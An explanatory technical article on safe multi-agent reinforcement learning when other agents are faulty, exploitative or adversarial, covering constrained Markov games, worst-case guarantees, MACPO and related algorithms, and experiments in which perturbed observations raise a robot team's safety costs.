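# Safe multi-agent learning when other agents are adversarial or non-compliant

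## What does it mean for a learning agent to be safe among other agents?

Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, such as robots or vehicles, learn by trial and error to do a task while keeping some measure of harm below a limit. The harm may be collisions, overloaded motors or financial losses. Most of the guarantees that researchers have proved for such systems assume that every agent learned under the same limits and continues to obey them. That assumption often fails on a public road or in a market, where the other agents belong to other owners, some malfunction, and some gain by ignoring the limits. How much of a guarantee still holds among such agents depends on its exact wording, which relies on a few definitions.

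### States, actions, rewards and costs

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of everything near a car at a junction. An *action* is what an agent does in that state, such as braking. A *policy*, usually written $\pi$, assigns a probability to each action in each state, so an agent may deliberately act at random. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores how well the task is going. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard model of this loop, the Markov decision process, in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent that does not know these probabilities beforehand uses experience to search for a policy with a high expected total reward.

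Designers usually record harm as a separate number, the *cost*, and put a ceiling on it. Such a limit is called a *constraint*, and a policy must keep it however much reward it could earn by breaking it. If this model instead subtracted harm from the reward, a large enough reward would outweigh any amount of harm, and the designer would have to guess how much weight to give each. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a weighted sum needs tuning and does not ensure that any particular limit holds.

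With several agents the model becomes a *constrained Markov game*. At each step $t$ all $n$ agents choose actions at once, and the joint action $\mathbf{a}_t$ moves a state $s_t$ that they all share. Each agent $i$ has a reward to raise, a cost $C^i$ and a limit $d^i$. Its constraint is

$$J_C^i(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^n)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,C^i(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\right]\le d^i .$$

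$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the randomness in the policies and the environment. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a collision at step 100 counts about 0.37 times as much as one at the start, so a discounted limit allows more harm if it comes late.

The left-hand side of the inequality depends on all $n$ policies, but agent $i$ chooses only one of them. Nearly every difficulty that non-compliant agents cause comes from this.

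Definitions differ in how directly they show that an agent's safety depends on other agents. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used set of simulated test tasks, each agent's cost depends on the state and that agent's own action. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the cost depend on the joint action, which suits collisions between agents that move at the same time. Even under the narrower definition, other agents can affect an agent's cost by changing the shared state. For example, a car that another car has pushed towards a wall incurs a cost for hitting it.

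Both works treat the fully cooperative case, in which all agents share one reward. This is reasonable for some systems. The multi-agent robots that Ji and colleagues describe are mostly single bodies divided among several agents, each of which controls some of the limbs or joints, so the agents have no reason to work against each other. A shared reward is less reasonable for two cars with different owners, whose interests can conflict.

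### The crossing game

The conflict arises even in a very small constrained Markov game. Two vehicles reach a narrow crossing at the same time, and each must choose Go or Yield without knowing the other's choice. The table lists the first vehicle's reward, then the second's.

| | Second vehicle goes | Second vehicle yields |
|---|---|---|
| **First vehicle goes** | 0, 0 and a collision (cost 1) | 3, 1 |
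| **First vehicle yields** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The game has one state and lasts one step, so discounting plays no part. A policy is a single number: the first vehicle goes with probability $p$, the second with probability $q$. They choose independently, with no traffic light or signal between them, so both go with probability $pq$. The first vehicle's expected reward is $3p(1-q)+(1-p)q$, and the second's is the same expression with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. The constraint is that the probability of a collision be at most 0.1:

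$$pq\le 0.1 .$$

One collision in ten crossings would be far too many on a real road, but the figure keeps the arithmetic simple. A collision and a standoff both give a reward of 0, so a vehicle that maximized only its reward would have no more reason to avoid a collision than a standoff. Only the constraint distinguishes the two, and each vehicle controls just one factor of the product in that constraint.

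### Limits on average and limits at every state

The inequality for the constrained Markov game limits only the average cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still do terribly in individual runs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a cost limit of 25 per episode (one complete run of the task). A policy incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well within the limit, but one episode in ten costs four times the limit. The learning has not failed here, because the policy satisfies the constraint.

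Trained policies show the same pattern, though less clearly. Tetteh and Fleming ran five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average, so they failed by either measure. On one task, however, Constrained Policy Optimization met the limit with an average cost of 19, while its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Its reward was also low, at 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms.

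Stricter constraints exist. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common forms of constraint. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state. An *almost-sure* constraint requires the total cost of a run to stay within its limit with probability 1, which rules out the ten bad episodes in the illustration. Other forms apply at every step separately, limiting either the expected cost of that step or, most strictly, the actual cost with probability 1. Kushwaha and colleagues give the torque on a robot's joint as an example that needs the strictest form, since exceeding the maximum once can ruin the hardware. The minimum distance between two cars is another. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) observes that even the milder step-by-step limits prevent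 a policy from making up for excess cost at one step by incurring less at another.

A limit on an average cost can sometimes enforce a chance constraint, if the designer chooses the cost well. Let $N$ be the number of steps that a run spends in unsafe states. The probability that $N$ is at least 1 is at most the average of $N$, so a policy that keeps the average of $N$ below $\delta$ also keeps the probability of any unsafe step below $\delta$. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a cost for humanoid and flying robots. Over a run of $T+1$ steps, each step in an unsafe state costs $1-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$ and each step in a safe one costs $-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$. The undiscounted total cost is then $N-\delta$, and the limit on its average is zero.

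The reverse implication does not hold. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.05 and a policy gets into danger in 4% of its runs, for ten steps each time. It satisfies the chance constraint, but the average of $N$ is 0.4, eight times the substitute's limit. In the crossing game the two constraints are equivalent, because a crossing lasts one step and its cost is either 0 or 1, so the expected cost equals the probability of a collision.

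Strict safety constraints can be computationally hard to satisfy. *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (2025) studies Markov games in which accumulated cost must stay within its budget at every moment of every run. Finding policies that satisfy such constraints is NP-hard even with only two players whose rewards are directly opposed, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. The paper does provide a fast approximate method.

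However, tightening the constraint does not stop other agents from causing violations. A rule against ever coming within two metres of another car is much stricter than a limit on the average number of collisions, but a reckless driver can just as easily make a careful driver break it.

### Four kinds of other agent

A *compliant* agent follows the policy or rule that the safety guarantee assumes it follows. At a junction, for example, a compliant car stops at the stop sign and lets the other car through. Every other agent is *non-compliant*, but agents depart from a rule for very different reasons.

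Some agents are faulty or indifferent. A car may run a stop sign because there is mud on its camera or because its driver is reading a message. Its behavior doesn't depend on what would harm others. An *exploitative* agent pursues its own reward by relying on the caution of others. For example, a driver who has learned that self-driving cars always brake may edge into a junction out of turn. This driver wants to get home sooner and does not want a crash. An *adversarial* agent acts to make another agent violate its constraints or fail. The standard example on the road is a driver who swerves in front of another car and brakes hard, hoping to be hit from behind and claim on the insurance.

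*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) draws similar distinctions for computer networks whose machines have many owners. It describes a backup service in which people store each other's files. Altruistic machines follow the protocol exactly, rational ones deviate whenever they benefit from doing so, and "Byzantine" ones may do anything, because they are broken or because someone malicious controls them. Older theory had only two classes, correct and faulty, and assumed a cap on the number of faulty machines. That cap is plausible for breakdowns but not for selfishness, since a deviation that benefits one machine is likely to benefit all of them. Aiyer and colleagues therefore assumed that fewer than a third of the machines were Byzantine and that all the rest were rational. Similarly, on the road, mud blinds a few cameras at a time, but if pushing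 in front of cautious cars saves time, it does so for every driver in the city.

The Byzantine class includes both broken and malicious machines, which suits a designer who wants protection against everything, but it is better to separate them when judging evidence. A fleet's accident record is good evidence about faults, because faults that were common last year will probably be common next year. It is much weaker evidence about adversaries, because an adversary looks for the rare situation in which a policy fails and causes it on purpose. A failure that occurred once in a million ordinary trips may occur on every trip the adversary arranges.

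A single action seldom shows which kind of agent took it. In the crossing game, a vehicle that goes may be following a rule that gives it priority, or its brakes may have failed. It may expect the other vehicle to yield so that it can collect the reward of 3, or it may accept a reward of 0 to cause a collision.

### Safe together, or safe whatever the others do

"These policies together are safe" is a very different claim from "my policy is safe whatever yours is", although the two sound alike. They differ in the order of the quantifiers "there is" and "for every".

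*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) presents a formal language built around this distinction. In one of its examples, several processors share a memory, and an engineer wants to be sure that one of them can never be locked out for good. An older logic could express that the processors can always act together so that this one eventually gets access, which the paper calls "collaborative possibility". The engineer needs "adversarial possibility", which means that the processor can secure access for itself no matter what the others do. A system may have the collaborative property and still leave the processor locked out for ever if the others do not cooperate.

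For a constrained Markov game, write $\pi^{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except agent $i$. Policies are *safe together* if $J_C^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\le d^i$ holds for every agent $i$ in that one combination. A *worst-case guarantee* asks for far more:

$$\text{there is a } \pi^i \text{ such that, for every } \pi^{-i},\quad J_C^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\le d^i .$$

Here agent $i$ chooses one policy first, and that policy must stay safe whatever the other agents then do. In practice, the others are usually assumed to choose their policies from a stated set, such as those that obey the physical limits of a car.

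Exchanging the two phrases gives a condition of intermediate strength: for every $\pi^{-i}$ there is a $\pi^i$ that keeps the constraint. *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023) states this condition for games in which each player has its own constraints. The $\pi^i$ that works may depend on $\pi^{-i}$, so the player has to know what the others will do before it chooses.

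Two cars meeting head-on in a lane without markings illustrate all three conditions. Each driver picks a side and stays there. If both keep to their own right, they pass, so those two policies are safe together. A driver who knows which side the other has picked always has a safe reply. But neither side is safe against both of the other driver's possible choices, and a driver who picks by tossing a coin hits the oncoming car half the time. If the oncoming driver tosses a coin, no reply is safe, even for a driver who knows this in advance, so even the intermediate condition fails.

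In the crossing game, any pair with $pq\le0.1$ is safe together. To guarantee safety in the worst case, the first vehicle needs a $p$ that satisfies this inequality for every $q$ from 0 to 1.

Training algorithms for teams aim for policies that are safe together. Testing a finished team checks the same thing, because every test run uses the one combination of policies that training produced. If one of those policies is replaced, $J_C^i$ may change for every remaining agent, even though none of them has changed its behaviour. A worst-case policy, where one exists, keeps an agent safe despite such replacements. But Kushwaha and colleagues caution that when others act recklessly, an agent may be unable to guarantee its own safety without giving up too much of its reward.

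## What do cooperative safe-learning algorithms guarantee?

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) presents MACPO, an algorithm designed to keep a cooperative team within its limits after every training update and to produce final policies that are safe together. Actions that look safe separately can still collide, as in the crossing game, so each agent's update has to respect the other agents' limits as well as its own.

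### How MACPO updates a team

The method must predict what an update will do before the team tries it. The *advantage* of an action is how much the expected total reward (or cost) would rise if an agent took that action now and everyone then followed the current policies. The *surrogate* is a forecast of a new policy's effect, calculated by averaging the advantages of that policy's actions over the states that the current policies visit.

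The forecast ignores the fact that new policies lead to new states, so it is reliable only for small changes. Each agent therefore searches within a *trust region*, a neighbourhood of its old policy. MACPO measures the distance from an old policy $\pi$ to a new one $\bar\pi$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\bar\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\bar\pi(a\mid s)},$$

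and takes its largest value over all states, $D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}$. The distance is zero if the policies are identical. It is infinite if the new policy never takes an action that the old one sometimes took.

One round of training then goes as follows.

1. The team runs its current policies and estimates the advantages, both for the reward that all agents share and for each agent's own cost.
2. The algorithm puts the agents in a random order.
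3. The first agent works out how far it can move before its change might push another agent's cost over the limit. Within that distance it chooses the policy with the best forecast reward, minus a penalty for distance, that also keeps its own forecast cost within its limit.
4. Each later agent does the same, but it takes the new policies of the agents before it as given and deducts the changes they have already made from its own allowance.

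Updating agents one at a time prevents a kind of accident that can happen when they update simultaneously. Suppose both vehicles in the crossing game always yield, and the shared reward is the sum of their two rewards. Either vehicle could raise it from 0 to 4 by switching to Go, but if both switch at once, they collide. If they update in turn, the second vehicle's update accounts for the first one's switch to Go.

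Gu and colleagues state a theorem that if the team starts with safe policies, this procedure keeps every later set of policies safe and never lowers the shared reward.

### The bound on rising costs

The theorem depends on a bound on how much an update can raise agent $i$'s cost. Write $\boldsymbol\pi$ for the old policies of the whole team and $\bar{\boldsymbol\pi}$ for the new ones. The bound is

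$$J_C^i(\bar{\boldsymbol\pi})\;\le\;J_C^i(\boldsymbol\pi)+L^i(\bar\pi^i)+\nu^i\sum_{h=1}^{n}D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^h,\bar\pi^h),\qquad \nu^i=\frac{4\gamma\,\max|A^i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The new cost is at most the old cost plus the surrogate $L^i$ plus a bound on the surrogate's error. This bound is the sum of all $n$ agents' policy changes multiplied by $\nu^i$, which grows with the largest cost advantage $A^i$.

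The crossing game shows that the bound is wrong in this form. In MACPO, each agent's cost depends on the state and its own action, so suppose a collision leads one step later to a "damaged" state, where the first vehicle incurs a cost of 1. At first, that vehicle always goes and the other always yields. As long as the other yields, neither Go nor Yield by the first vehicle can cause a collision, so both actions have a cost advantage of zero. In the damaged state, the cost is 1 whatever the vehicle does, so the advantages there are also zero. Both $L^1$ and $\nu^1$ are therefore zero, and the bound implies that the first vehicle's cost cannot rise. But if the second vehicle starts to go in one crossing out of ten, the probability of a collision rises from 0 to 0.1, and the first vehicle's expected cost rises too.

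The mistake is in how the proof uses the advantage. It borrows an inequality from single-agent theory that holds here if $A^i$ is the advantage of the whole team's joint action. Gu and colleagues instead use the advantage of agent $i$'s action alone, averaged over the other agents' old policies, which leaves out the direct effect of a partner's new policy. Kushwaha and colleagues repeat the same bound in their survey. Using the joint-action advantage would make the inequality correct, but the surrogate would then depend on every agent's new policy, so an agent could no longer forecast its cost from its own policy change alone. The proof of the safety theorem has the same gap.

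The corrected bound is still so loose that it is nearly useless for updates of ordinary size, even when every agent complies. With $\gamma=0.99$ and advantages no larger than 1, $\nu$ is $4\times0.99/0.01^2=39{,}600$. To keep the last term below 1, the agents' KL changes must sum to less than about 0.000025. An agent that brakes half the time in some state reaches that limit by itself if the update raises its braking probability to 50.4%. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, but the last term alone reaches 100 when the same agent's braking probability rises from 50% to 53.6%.

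The inequality gives no protection against a non-compliant agent. Its sum includes every agent's KL change, and trust regions keep that sum small only because every agent accepts one. If a vehicle that always yielded now never yields, its KL change is infinite, and so is the right-hand side of the inequality. The other agents cannot compensate by changing less, because their terms are never negative.

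### The algorithm that people run

The exact procedure is impractical with neural networks because it would have to compare old and new policies at every possible state. The version of MACPO that Gu and colleagues tested limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies over the states the team visits, instead of the maximum over all states. It replaces the reward and cost forecasts with linear approximations estimated from samples. It also drops the $\nu$ term from each agent's cost constraint, along with the deductions for changes that other agents have made. Each agent therefore has only an estimate that its own cost will stay within its limit. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that an update can still produce a policy that breaks the constraint, and they add a recovery step that lowers the cost when this happens.

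Replacing the maximum with an average matters for safety because accidents tend to happen in unusual states. Suppose an agent brakes 99% of the time in a situation that makes up one step in 10,000, and an update cuts this to 1%. The KL change in that state is large, about 4.5, but it adds only 0.00045 to the average.

The experiments mostly used simulated walking robots, with control of each robot divided among several agents and areas that the robot had to avoid. The practical algorithm, MACPO, kept costs close to zero, while three algorithms without constraints often violated the limits. It did so even when it started from unsafe policies, which the theorem doesn't cover. This is good evidence that the method can train a team whose members all keep to what they learned, but it is no evidence about what happens when the agent controlling one leg stops cooperating. *Vulnerability Analysis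 for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured much higher costs when an attacker disturbed what some members of such teams observed.

A later paper, *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025), bases its cost guarantee on the same principle. The proof relies on a small enough KL divergence between the old and new joint policies to keep costs within their limits.

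### MAPPO-Lagrangian

Gu and colleagues also proposed a simpler algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, which puts a price $\lambda$ on harm. In outline, it maximizes

$$J_R-\lambda\,(J_C-d),$$

where $J_R$ is the expected reward, $J_C$ the expected cost and $d$ the limit. The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls, though never below zero, while the cost is under it. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess the right weight for harm in advance. To keep updates small, the algorithm limits how much credit an agent can get for making any action more or less likely.

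This method does not guarantee safety at each update, since the team can exceed its cost limit while the penalty weight is still rising. Gu and colleagues note that the five adjustment steps they allowed per update can be too few early in training. In their tests, the method generally earned more reward than MACPO. The penalty weight reflects the costs this team incurred during training and is not used once the policies are fixed, so it will not rise if a teammate later becomes reckless.

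When a whole team shares one constraint, a single penalty also ignores how much each agent contributed to a violation. In *SafeDiSTL*, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) describe three warehouse robots carrying one load past an obstacle. One has to push sideways while the other two keep moving forward. Penalizing all three equally when the load hits the obstacle gives them conflicting corrections, and they get stuck. SafeDiSTL calculates how strongly each robot's action influenced the violation and divides the penalty in proportion. In the transport tasks, it finished safely 1.6 to 5.1 times as often as the constrained algorithms it was compared with. But the calculation holds the teammates' recorded actions fixed, so each robot learns which correction is useful given what these teammates do.

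### Limits at every state

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian limit only the average cost. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) requires the team to satisfy its constraint at every state it visits. From some states no policy can do this, a problem that average limits can hide. For example, a car that is one metre from a wall and moving fast hasn't crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash, so it makes no sense to search for the best safe policy from that state.

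Their algorithm therefore looks for the states from which the team can stay safe for ever. Let $h(x)\ge0$ mean that state $x$ is acceptable. For a given joint policy, the *safety value* of a state is

$$V_h(x)=\inf_{t\ge0}\;\gamma_h^{\,t+1}h(x_t),$$

the worst discounted value of $h$ on the path that starts there, with its own discount factor $\gamma_h$. It is non-negative exactly when the path never enters an unacceptable state. The states with a non-negative value form the policy's *controlled invariant set*. Each agent learns a safety policy, which tries to enlarge this set, and a task policy, which earns reward inside it. Outside the set, the agents simply use their safety policies.

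The agents again update one at a time, which saves a great deal of computation. With ten agents and five actions each, the algorithm compares 50 actions per state instead of nearly 10 million joint actions. At each turn, an agent may choose only from the actions that keep the team in the set, given the others' actions $u_{-i}$:

$$U_i(x,u_{-i})=\{\,u_i:\;V_h(f(x,u_i,u_{-i}))\ge0\,\}.$$

Here $f$ gives the next state. Li and Azizan prove that the procedure converges to a *generalized Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies that satisfies the shared constraint and in which no agent can raise the shared reward by changing only its own policy without violating that constraint. In the crossing game with collisions forbidden, (Go, Yield) is such an equilibrium. If the first vehicle yields instead, the shared reward drops from 4 to 0, and if the second goes, the vehicles collide. The same holds for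 (Yield, Go) with the roles swapped.

This kind of equilibrium may not be the best the team could do, since an improvement may require two agents to change together. The algorithm may also find a safe region smaller than the largest possible one. The proof covers games with finitely many states and actions and no randomness in how states change. For robots with continuous movements, Li and Azizan could not compute the sets of allowed actions, so their practical algorithm goes back to penalizing violations. It reduced violations in their tests, but there is no proof that it eliminates them.

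The guarantee depends on the other agents in two ways. The formula for $U_i$ contains their actions, so Go is an allowed action for the first vehicle only if the second yields. The safety value also treats an action as safe if the team could still recover by having *every* agent switch to its safety policy. If one agent doesn't switch, a state inside the set may no longer be safe.

### Def-MARL and zero violations

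Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, also allow no violation at any step. They explain that an adjustable penalty on violations works badly in this case because, when the limit is zero and the measured violation can't be negative, the penalty's weight can rise but never fall. As the weight grows, each remaining violation causes a larger correction to the policy, and training becomes unstable.

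Their algorithm, Def-MARL, avoids the price by giving the team a budget $z$ for the effort its task may take. Let $J$ be that effort (the opposite of reward) and let $h$ now be positive when there is a violation. For each budget, training looks for the policy that minimizes

$$\max\{\,h(\pi),\;J(\pi)-z\,\}.$$

If the result is zero or less, the policy is safe and stays within the budget. A tight budget may have no such policy, so the algorithm searches for the smallest budget that has one. Because $z$ is subtracted rather than multiplied, changing it doesn't magnify the corrections during training.

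Def-MARL trains the agents together, but afterwards each agent searches for its own budget using its observations and messages from nearby agents. In simulation, it was about as safe as the most cautious alternatives and performed about as well as the most aggressive ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on small quadcopters in two collaborative tasks and recorded no safety failures.

However, each drone forecasts future violations by assuming that all the others fly the policies they learned with it, so a drone with different software could make that forecast wrong. The flights were a substantial test and show that the method can transfer from simulation to physical drones, but every drone in them was compliant.

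### Constraint-manifold control

Another approach is to enforce safety with a fixed controller instead of the learned policy. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a learned planner chooses a nearby target for each agent, and the controller decides how to move there. For every safety condition $h\le0$, the controller tracks the remaining margin $\mu\ge0$, so that $h+\mu=0$. It then removes any part of the planned movement that would break this equation. The states that satisfy the equation form the "constraint manifold" in the title.

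The accompanying theorem guarantees that the whole group stays safe for all time if every agent runs this controller and starts within its constraints, under some further technical assumptions. In simulation, between 98.6% and 99.9% of agents stayed safe for an entire run, depending on the task. The violations arose because the computer acts in discrete steps while the theorem assumes continuous time, and because each agent sees only part of its surroundings and considers only its nearest neighbours. Most of the safety came from the fixed controller. Without the learned planner, it still kept at least 96.9% of agents safe, though far fewer reached their goals in several tasks.

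Guo and colleagues also took planners trained with three agents and tested them in groups of up to 21, where safety remained almost perfect. This is an advance over policies that work only in the team they trained with. But all 21 agents ran the same controller, so the test varied the number of neighbours but not their behaviour.

The assumption about neighbours is easiest to see in the braking distance. When two agents approach each other, the controller keeps a margin of

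$$\frac{v^2}{2\,(2a_{\max})}$$

plus a small constant, where $v$ is their closing speed and $a_{\max}$ is the hardest that one agent can brake. The factor of 2 in the brackets counts the braking of both. At a closing speed of 4 m/s, with each agent able to brake at 2 m/s², the margin is 2 metres. If the neighbour simply keeps its speed, the agent has to cancel the closing speed alone and needs 4 metres. If the neighbour accelerates towards it at 2 m/s², then on a straight line the agent's braking only keeps the closing speed from growing, and no margin is enough.

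### How much harm can one replaced partner do?

All of these guarantees assume that the agents keep the policies or controllers that the proofs rely on. If one partner's policy changes only slightly, the damage can be bounded without knowing anything about the task. The *total variation* distance measures this change as half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new action probabilities. If this distance is at most $\delta$ in every state, the old and new partner can be simulated side by side so that, in any given state, they choose the same action with probability at least $1-\delta$.

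Now run the old team and the new team from the same starting state, with the same random events wherever possible. The two runs remain identical until the partner's choices first differ. The probability that they have differed by step $t$, counting from zero, is at most $(t+1)\delta$. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the expected costs at that step differ by no more than this probability. Adding up the discounted steps gives the *replacement bound*:

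$$\left|J_C^i(\text{new})-J_C^i(\text{old})\right|\;\le\;\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(t+1)\,\delta\;=\;\frac{\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Kushwaha and colleagues give a related bound for a single agent updating its own policy, based on the average change in that policy over the states the agent visits. The replacement bound needs no advantage values and holds when any partner changes, for any reason. It also offers a way to repair MACPO's safety guarantee. If every agent has some margin left under its limit, the team can cap the sum of its members' changes so that no cost rises by more than the smallest margin. The updates would be tiny, and they would stop once any agent had no margin left.

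With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is $10{,}000\,\delta$, so a partner that acts differently in one decision out of 10,000 can add at most 1 to the discounted cost. At one decision in 100, the bound is 100, which is the highest possible cost, so it is uninformative. This is partly because the formula is loose. Using the exact probability $1-(1-\delta)^{t+1}$ in place of $(t+1)\delta$ lowers the bound to about 50. No general bound can be lower, because a partner may have a 1 in 100 chance at every step of pushing an agent into a state where it incurs the full cost forever.

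A fault that occurs in only one situation needs a different calculation. If a partner ignores one particular stop sign, its behavior in that state has changed completely, so $\delta$ may be 1 even if it almost never reaches that junction. But runs with and without the fault can differ only after the partner gets there. If that happens in one run out of 1,000, the discounted cost rises by at most $0.001/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.1. This estimate is useful for a known fault but unsafe against an adversary, which can change its route to reach the stop sign more often.

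The crossing game has only one step, so the replacement bound is $\delta$. If the vehicles start from (Go, Yield) and the second vehicle instead goes with probability $q$, its policy has changed by exactly $q$. The probability of a collision also rises from 0 to $q$, reaching 1 if the second vehicle never yields.

This can happen even when the second vehicle is neither faulty nor hostile. One manufacturer's cars may have learned (Go, Yield) and another's (Yield, Go), each with a perfect safety record in its own tests. If the first vehicle comes from the first manufacturer and the second vehicle from the other, both go and collide every time.

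## What happens in experiments when team members stop complying?

The two manufacturers' cars collide because neither was trained with the other. Researchers can create such mismatches on purpose and measure the harm. The mildest version leaves every policy unchanged and alters only what some agents observe, as a badly fitted sensor would.

### Slightly wrong observations

In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong ran this test with MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian, WCMASAC and HASAC-Lag. WCMASAC limits the average cost of the worst outcomes instead of all outcomes. HASAC-Lag penalizes average cost, as MAPPO-Lagrangian does, but it reuses experience from earlier policies.

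Six agents share control of two simulated robot hands that have to turn two objects around each other. An episode's cost is the number of steps at which one particular finger leaves its permitted range. After training, Zhu and colleagues froze the policies and slightly altered the observations of one, two or three agents, picked at random. Some alterations were random noise. Others were targeted, meaning that the researchers used full knowledge of the team's policies to choose alterations to raise the team's expected cost. The table gives the average cost per episode.

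| Algorithm | No alteration | Targeted, 1 agent | Targeted, 2 agents | Targeted, 3 agents | Random noise, 3 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 | 128.8 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 26.3 | 8.1 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 46.8 | 46.9 |

The cost for the team trained with MAPPO-Lagrangian stayed at zero under random noise, even with three agents affected. Targeted alterations within the same size limit raised it to 21.4, an increase that a test with sensor noise alone would have missed.

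With three agents affected, by contrast, noise raised the costs of MACPO and HASAC-Lag about as much as targeted alterations did, so ordinary faults are enough to make these teams much less safe. For MACPO, the difference between the two was 1.0, while the standard deviations were above 40.

WCMASAC's constraint applies to the worst outcomes, but its cost more than tripled. During training, the worst outcomes came from runs in which every agent observed its surroundings correctly, so the algorithm was not trained to handle worse ones.

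With three agents under targeted alteration, the average reward in each of the four teams was 0.3% to 2.1% higher than normal. Reward and cost can rise together because a safety limit often keeps a team from taking actions that would bring more reward. An operator who watched only the reward would not have noticed a problem. Random noise was easier to spot in the MACPO and HASAC-Lag teams, where it lowered the reward by 5% to 8%.

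The paper gives no numerical cost limit for the hand task, so its results show how much the harm increased but not whether a team that had satisfied its constraint then violated it.

### How harm grows with the number of affected agents

Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the damage. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest allowed alteration to an observation, and let $L$ be the fastest rate at which an agent's action probabilities can change as its observation changes. An affected agent's policy then moves by at most $L\epsilon$ in total variation. Let $B$ be the most that one agent can change the team's expected future cost by choosing a different action in a given state while the others' actions stay the same. If $m$ agents are affected for a single step,

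$$\text{increase in expected cost}\;\le\;2m^2L\epsilon B .$$

By this formula, three affected agents could do nine times as much harm as one. The measured harm grew much more slowly. Under targeted alteration, the increase over the normal cost was 1.6 to 3.2 times as large with three affected agents as with one.

An upper bound can be loose without being wrong, and this one is looser than it needs to be. The proof multiplies the largest possible change in the group's joint policy, $mL\epsilon$, by the largest possible effect of changing all $m$ actions, $mB$. Suppose instead that the alterations reach the agents one after another. Each adds at most $L\epsilon B$ to the expected cost, whatever the other agents are doing, so the total increase is at most

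$$mL\epsilon B .$$

If the alterations continue for the whole run, the increase is at most $mL\epsilon B/(1-\gamma)$, which is still proportional to $m$. The paper's own bound for a whole run includes a term that grows with the cube of $m$.

Even under a bound proportional to $m$, the harm from several affected agents together can exceed the sum of their separate harms. Suppose both vehicles in the crossing game normally yield, and a corrupted observation makes a vehicle go one time in ten. If only one vehicle is affected, there are no collisions, because the other still yields. If both are affected, they collide in one crossing out of a hundred, which is still far below the linear bound of 0.2.

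The number of affected agents mattered more than the size of the alterations. When targeted attacks affected two or three agents in the team trained with WCMASAC, they did the most damage at around $\epsilon=0.06$, and larger alterations did not reliably increase the damage.

The experiments don't test agents that are free to choose any action, because the affected agents still follow their trained policies and only misjudge the situation slightly. A hostile agent with the same knowledge could copy whatever a misled agent does, or do something worse, so three hostile agents could do at least as much damage as the table shows. The bound is also much weaker for hostile agents, because $L\epsilon$ has to be replaced by 1, the largest possible change in a policy.

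The unaffected agents may be able to compensate. Zhu and colleagues show that when a team is exactly at its cost limit and some agents start to raise the cost slightly, the others have an action that cancels the increase, as long as their own actions affect the cost. However, their trained policies are not guaranteed to choose that action, since the agents may never have encountered a misbehaving teammate. An obvious remedy is to include such teammates in training.

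### Training with faulty teammates

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, gave each agent a hidden type, cooperative or hostile, at the start of every training episode. Cooperative agents follow the policy they are learning, while hostile agents follow a separate policy that the algorithm trains to minimize the team's shared reward. The other agents have to infer who is hostile from what they observe.

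Some earlier methods looked for a single policy that did best on average over all the agents who might be hostile. This leads to a compromise that suits none of the cases well. Li, Guo and colleagues let the policy depend on what an agent has come to believe. Let $\theta$ stand for the types of all the agents, $H$ for the agent's history of observations and $V_\theta(s)$ for the expected shared reward from state $s$. The team looks for

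$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(s)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the team's policy and $\hat\pi$ is the hostile agent's. The probabilities $p(\theta\mid H)$ change as evidence comes in. In theory they follow Bayes' rule, and in the experiments a neural network estimates them.

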